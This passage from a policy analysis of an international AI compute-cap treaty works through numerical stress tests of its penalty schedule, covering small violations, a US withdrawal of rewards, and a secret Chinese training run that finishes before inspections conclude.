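A government might also try many small violations, each too doubtful to punish. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter this. Suppose each violation is worth 4 to the violator, a check flags 80 per cent of violations, and the violator can explain away half of those flags. A fee of 12 for every unexplained flag would cost the violator an average of 4.8 per violation, more than it gains. An honest operator that is flagged in 10 per cent of checks, and can explain three-quarters of those flags, would pay an average of 0.3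 per check.

### Test 2: a new government stops the rewards

Two years into the third stage, a new American president ends the licences for rented chips, although inspectors have certified that China is complying. China has lost rewards worth 35 but can still lose collateral worth 65 if it cheats. The pressure on it falls from 63 to 41, just above 40. That pressure might keep China inside the cap while the panel rules on the breach, but probably not until the next presidential election.

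The outcome depends on whether the new president can also take the collateral. Qatar refroze Iran's money in 2023 at Washington's request. If China expects a 25 per cent chance that a new government will take its collateral and rewards whatever it does, the threat of losing them affects its choice only in the other 75 per cent of cases. The pressure is then 47, and China still complies. If the chance is above about 37 per cent, the pressure drops below 40 and the schedule fails, even if no one has broken it yet.

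The American collateral should make the president hesitate to stop the licences. He can't do it in secret, so he would almost certainly lose chips worth 65 and magnets worth 35. The United States had no such deposit to lose when it left the Iran deal in 2018. But the collateral won't deter a president who gains 60 in political support and cares only half as much as the country does about the lost chips and magnets, because he counts their loss as only 50.

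If he also leaves the cap, V rises for China, because it would be holding back alone. At a V of 90, no pressure in the schedule is enough, and the withdrawal clause lets China leave with its collateral. The agreement would then be hard to revive. Pauly notes that after the American withdrawal, Iran refused a new bargain because it expected to be cheated again, even though the threatened economic damage was just as severe.

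### Test 3: a secret project finishes first

Suppose China has hidden 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips and uses them for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, the run takes about 69 days. Once inspectors flag the site, China has five days to explain and one day to let them in. The inspection takes 20 days and the panel's decision another 20, so the penalty comes 46 days after the flag.

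Inspectors must therefore flag the site within the first 23 days. If a flag is equally likely on any day, only a third of the flags come in time. If we also assume that a country with the finished model can ignore any penalty, t falls from 0.64 to 0.21 and the pressure falls from 63 to 20, so China cheats.

An emergency rule would help. If a suspected site could finish a forbidden run before the normal procedure ended, it would have to shut down as soon as inspectors arrived, and the panel would decide afterwards. Refusing to admit inspectors would count as a serious breach. If the rule cut the delay to ten days, t would be about 0.55 and the pressure 54, enough to hold. Some honest data centres would lose days of work, so the accuser has to pay when inspectors find nothing.

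Faster inspections would not be enough if a government valued the finished model much more highly. If it valued the model at 300, because it expected to dominate its rivals permanently, deterring it would take a punishment of about 560, more than five times the schedule's maximum. Neither side is likely to deposit that much.

The schedule would also become less effective over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, 50,000 hidden chips could match the 69-day run in under eight days, before even the emergency procedure had finished.

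The number of hidden chips then matters more than the size of the penalty. With 5,000 hidden chips, the original run would take almost two years, and after two more years of progress it would take 77 days. The ten-day procedure could work in either case. The first stage, in which each side declares its chips, should therefore last longer than six months if inspectors can't account for nearly all of them, even though this would delay the cap.
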